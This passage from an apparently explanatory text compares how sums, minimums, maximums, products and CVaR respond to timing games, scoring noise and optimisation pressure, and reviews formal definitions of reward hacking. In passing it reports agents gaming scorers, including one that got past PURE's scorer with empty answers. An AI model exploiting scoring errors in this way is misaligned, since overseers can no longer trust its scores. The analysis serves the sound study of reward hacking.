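Restarting also has a benefit under a minimum, because a new run gives the agent a reason to do well again after one terrible step. The designer can keep that benefit by choosing when runs restart and counting every run, including abandoned ones.

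### Why a linear total resists timing games

Even when the designer fixes the dates of each run, an agent may be able to choose which run a step falls in. Suppose a robot has one delivery that will score 0.3 this week and one that will score 0.4 next week, while all its others score 0.9. The average weekly minimum is 0.35. If the robot brings the second bad delivery forward, the minimums are 0.3 and 0.9, which average 0.6. A limit of one lapse a week instead gives the robot a reason to keep the two bad deliveries in separate weeks. Under the maximum, the robot should spread its best deliveries over different weeks. The undiscounted sum over both weeks stays the same wherever the deliveries fall.

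*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) studies this property in employment contracts. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes that paper's model, in which an agent sells one unit or nothing in each period. She sees all her past sales and can adjust her effort at any time. The firm pays her once, at the end, and may base her pay on the whole history of sales. The best scheme is a base salary plus the same bonus for every sale. Her pay then depends on how many sales she makes, not on when she makes them, and her best effort is the same in every period.

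The result depends on the agent's freedom to respond to her own progress. The economist James Mirrlees analysed an agent who chooses her effort once, before random noise affects her output. A fixed wage with a very harsh penalty for extremely low output can then work almost perfectly, because such output is strong evidence that she was lazy. If she can watch her progress, the scheme performs poorly. In the continuous version of the model, an agent who watches her progress can produce almost any distribution of final totals. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this freedom partly explains their result, because it lets agents exploit complicated pay schemes.

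The model also assumes that the agent has exponential utility and that effort costs her money, so her past earnings don't change her attitude to the next sale. With most other utility functions, a salesperson who had already earned a lot might respond less to the same bonus. The model also pays her at the end, so she gains nothing by being paid sooner. If a designer discounts sales by 1 per cent a day, timing matters again, because bringing a sale forward by 30 days raises its value by 35 per cent.

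These assumptions explain why linear pay is the best scheme in the model. Its immunity to timing games requires only that every unit adds the same amount whenever it comes, and that the agent doesn't care when she gets the credit. An undiscounted sum meets the first condition, but it can't express most of the norms that lead designers to choose other operators.

Linear pay also doesn't prevent manipulation of the units. If a salesperson earns a bonus per order, she can split one order into two. Holmström gives the more serious example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. He models such cases with two activities, real work $e_1$ and manipulation $e_2$, which both raise the measured output $e_1 + e_2$, although only real work has value. Suppose each activity costs the agent half its square, and she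 earns $\alpha$ per unit of measured output. She then chooses $\alpha$ of each, so the total gain is

$$\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 = \alpha - \alpha^2 .$$

The gain is highest when $\alpha = 1/2$. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the loss from manipulation cancels all the benefit of the real work.

### What scoring noise does to each operator

An operator can also distort comparisons when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose every step deserves a score of 0.9, but the inspector's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

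| Measure | Without errors | Expected over 10 steps | Expected over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a score below 0.7 | 0 | 21% | 90% |

The minimum therefore penalizes long runs. Ten steps that each merit 0.85 have an expected minimum score of 0.70, which is higher than the expected minimum for 100 steps that each merit 0.9. The maximum favors long runs for the same reason, unless the scale stops at 1. A zero-tolerance rule with a standard of 0.7 would fail nine in ten of the 100-step runs, even though every step merits 0.9.

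Independent errors don't change the expected product, which stays at 0.35 for ten steps. Errors shared by all steps in a run can raise it. If some inspectors are lenient and others strict, with the same standard deviation of 0.1 between them, the expected product rises to about 0.58, because lenient inspectors raise the product by more than strict ones lower it.

A designer can correct for run length by comparing a run's minimum only with the minimums of runs of the same length, or by using a low quantile instead. In a long run, a tenth of these scores fall below about 0.77, however many steps there are. But a quantile, like value at risk, ignores how bad the scores below it are.

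### Which errors optimisation selects

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the apparent improvement is luck when a designer picks the best of many policies by a noisy score. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the measured score and true quality, a share $\rho^2$ of the gain is real and $1 - \rho^2$ is error. The total gain from picking the best of $N$ candidates grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so testing more candidates increases both the real gain and the error.

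The share of the gain that is error depends on the operator. Suppose all the steps of a policy have the same true worth, which varies between policies with a standard deviation of 0.05. The designer tests each policy on one run of 100 steps, with the same scoring errors as before. With the mean, these errors largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01, so about 4 per cent of the gain is error. With the minimum, the error has a standard deviation of about 0.043, and roughly 42 per cent of the gain is error. The maximum does just as badly. Averaging the minimum over ten runs per policy reduces the share to about 7 per cent.

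The choice of operator also determines which scoring errors are worth exploiting. Under a sum, an overestimate of 0.1 adds the same amount at every step, so the agent benefits from finding steps that the scorer overrates and repeating them. Under a product, the same overestimate raises the result most when it falls on the lowest score. Under a threshold, only errors that move a score across the threshold matter. Under CVaR, the agent gains from errors in the worst runs, for example by making a disaster look harmless.

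The minimum protects well against occasional scoring errors. Suppose an agent does every step badly, and the scorer wrongly accepts each bad step with probability 0.1. Over ten steps, the agent gets a perfect maximum 65 per cent of the time and a perfect minimum once in ten billion runs. But if the scorer wrongly rejects good steps at the same rate, an agent that does every step well gets a perfect minimum only 35 per cent of the time. The minimum also does not protect against an error that the agent can repeat at will, as happened when an agent gamed PURE's scorer with empty answers.

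Rare but enormous scoring errors are the most dangerous under heavy optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting for ever higher scores. If extreme values are more common in true quality than in the errors, selection continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then lowers true quality. The maximum is especially vulnerable to such errors because a single one decides the result.

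### Whether the theory of reward hacking covers other operators

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave gaming a formal definition. Let $J_1$ be a policy's true value and $J_2$ its value under the substitute score that the agent optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi').$$

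Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the measured score and lower the true one. The definition concerns whether such a pair exists, not whether training would find it.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and the bedroom, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. But this fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9, while another cleans only the attic. The first policy is worth more to the owner (1.9 versus 1) but scores lower (0.9 versus 1).

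Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, an unhackable pair must rank them identically, unless one of the two gives every policy the same value. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the finite-set result, to rule out a special case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.

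Both papers define a policy's value as an expected discounted sum. The main proof by Skalse and colleagues also depends on this value being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, so their theorem doesn't directly cover a minimum, a product or CVaR. The 2026 paper replaces linearity with a weaker property of smooth functions, but to study errors in an agent's model of the world rather than other operators.

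Part of the argument extends to other operators. Skalse and colleagues give a shorter proof for agents that can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole run. It assumes only that the value of this mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' values, and that best and worst policies exist. The first assumption holds for any average over runs, including the average minimum, maximum or product, so changing the operator within the run doesn't avoid the problem for these agents.

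Changing how the objective combines runs can prevent hacking in special cases. The ferry company's CVaR at ten per million rises as the risk of sinking falls below that level, and is 0 for every more dangerous route. It never ranks a more dangerous route above a safer one, so it is an unhackable substitute for the true chance of a safe crossing, though it treats all routes above that risk level as equal. This works only because both measures use the same accurate record of sinkings. If the company can relabel a sinking as a delay, it can raise its CVaR without making any route safer.

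*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict definition's condition for an unhackable score too restrictive, and argues that a definition should separate reasonable substitutes from scores unrelated to the goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) counts a single training update as reward hacking if it raises the measured return and lowers the intended one. This definition is easier to test on agents such as the video editor, whose two scores moved in opposite directions, though its formal statement also uses a discounted sum.

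*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must neglect the aspects of quality they omit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the expected value of a substitute reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently limited agent can get better results than today's with some substitute reward.
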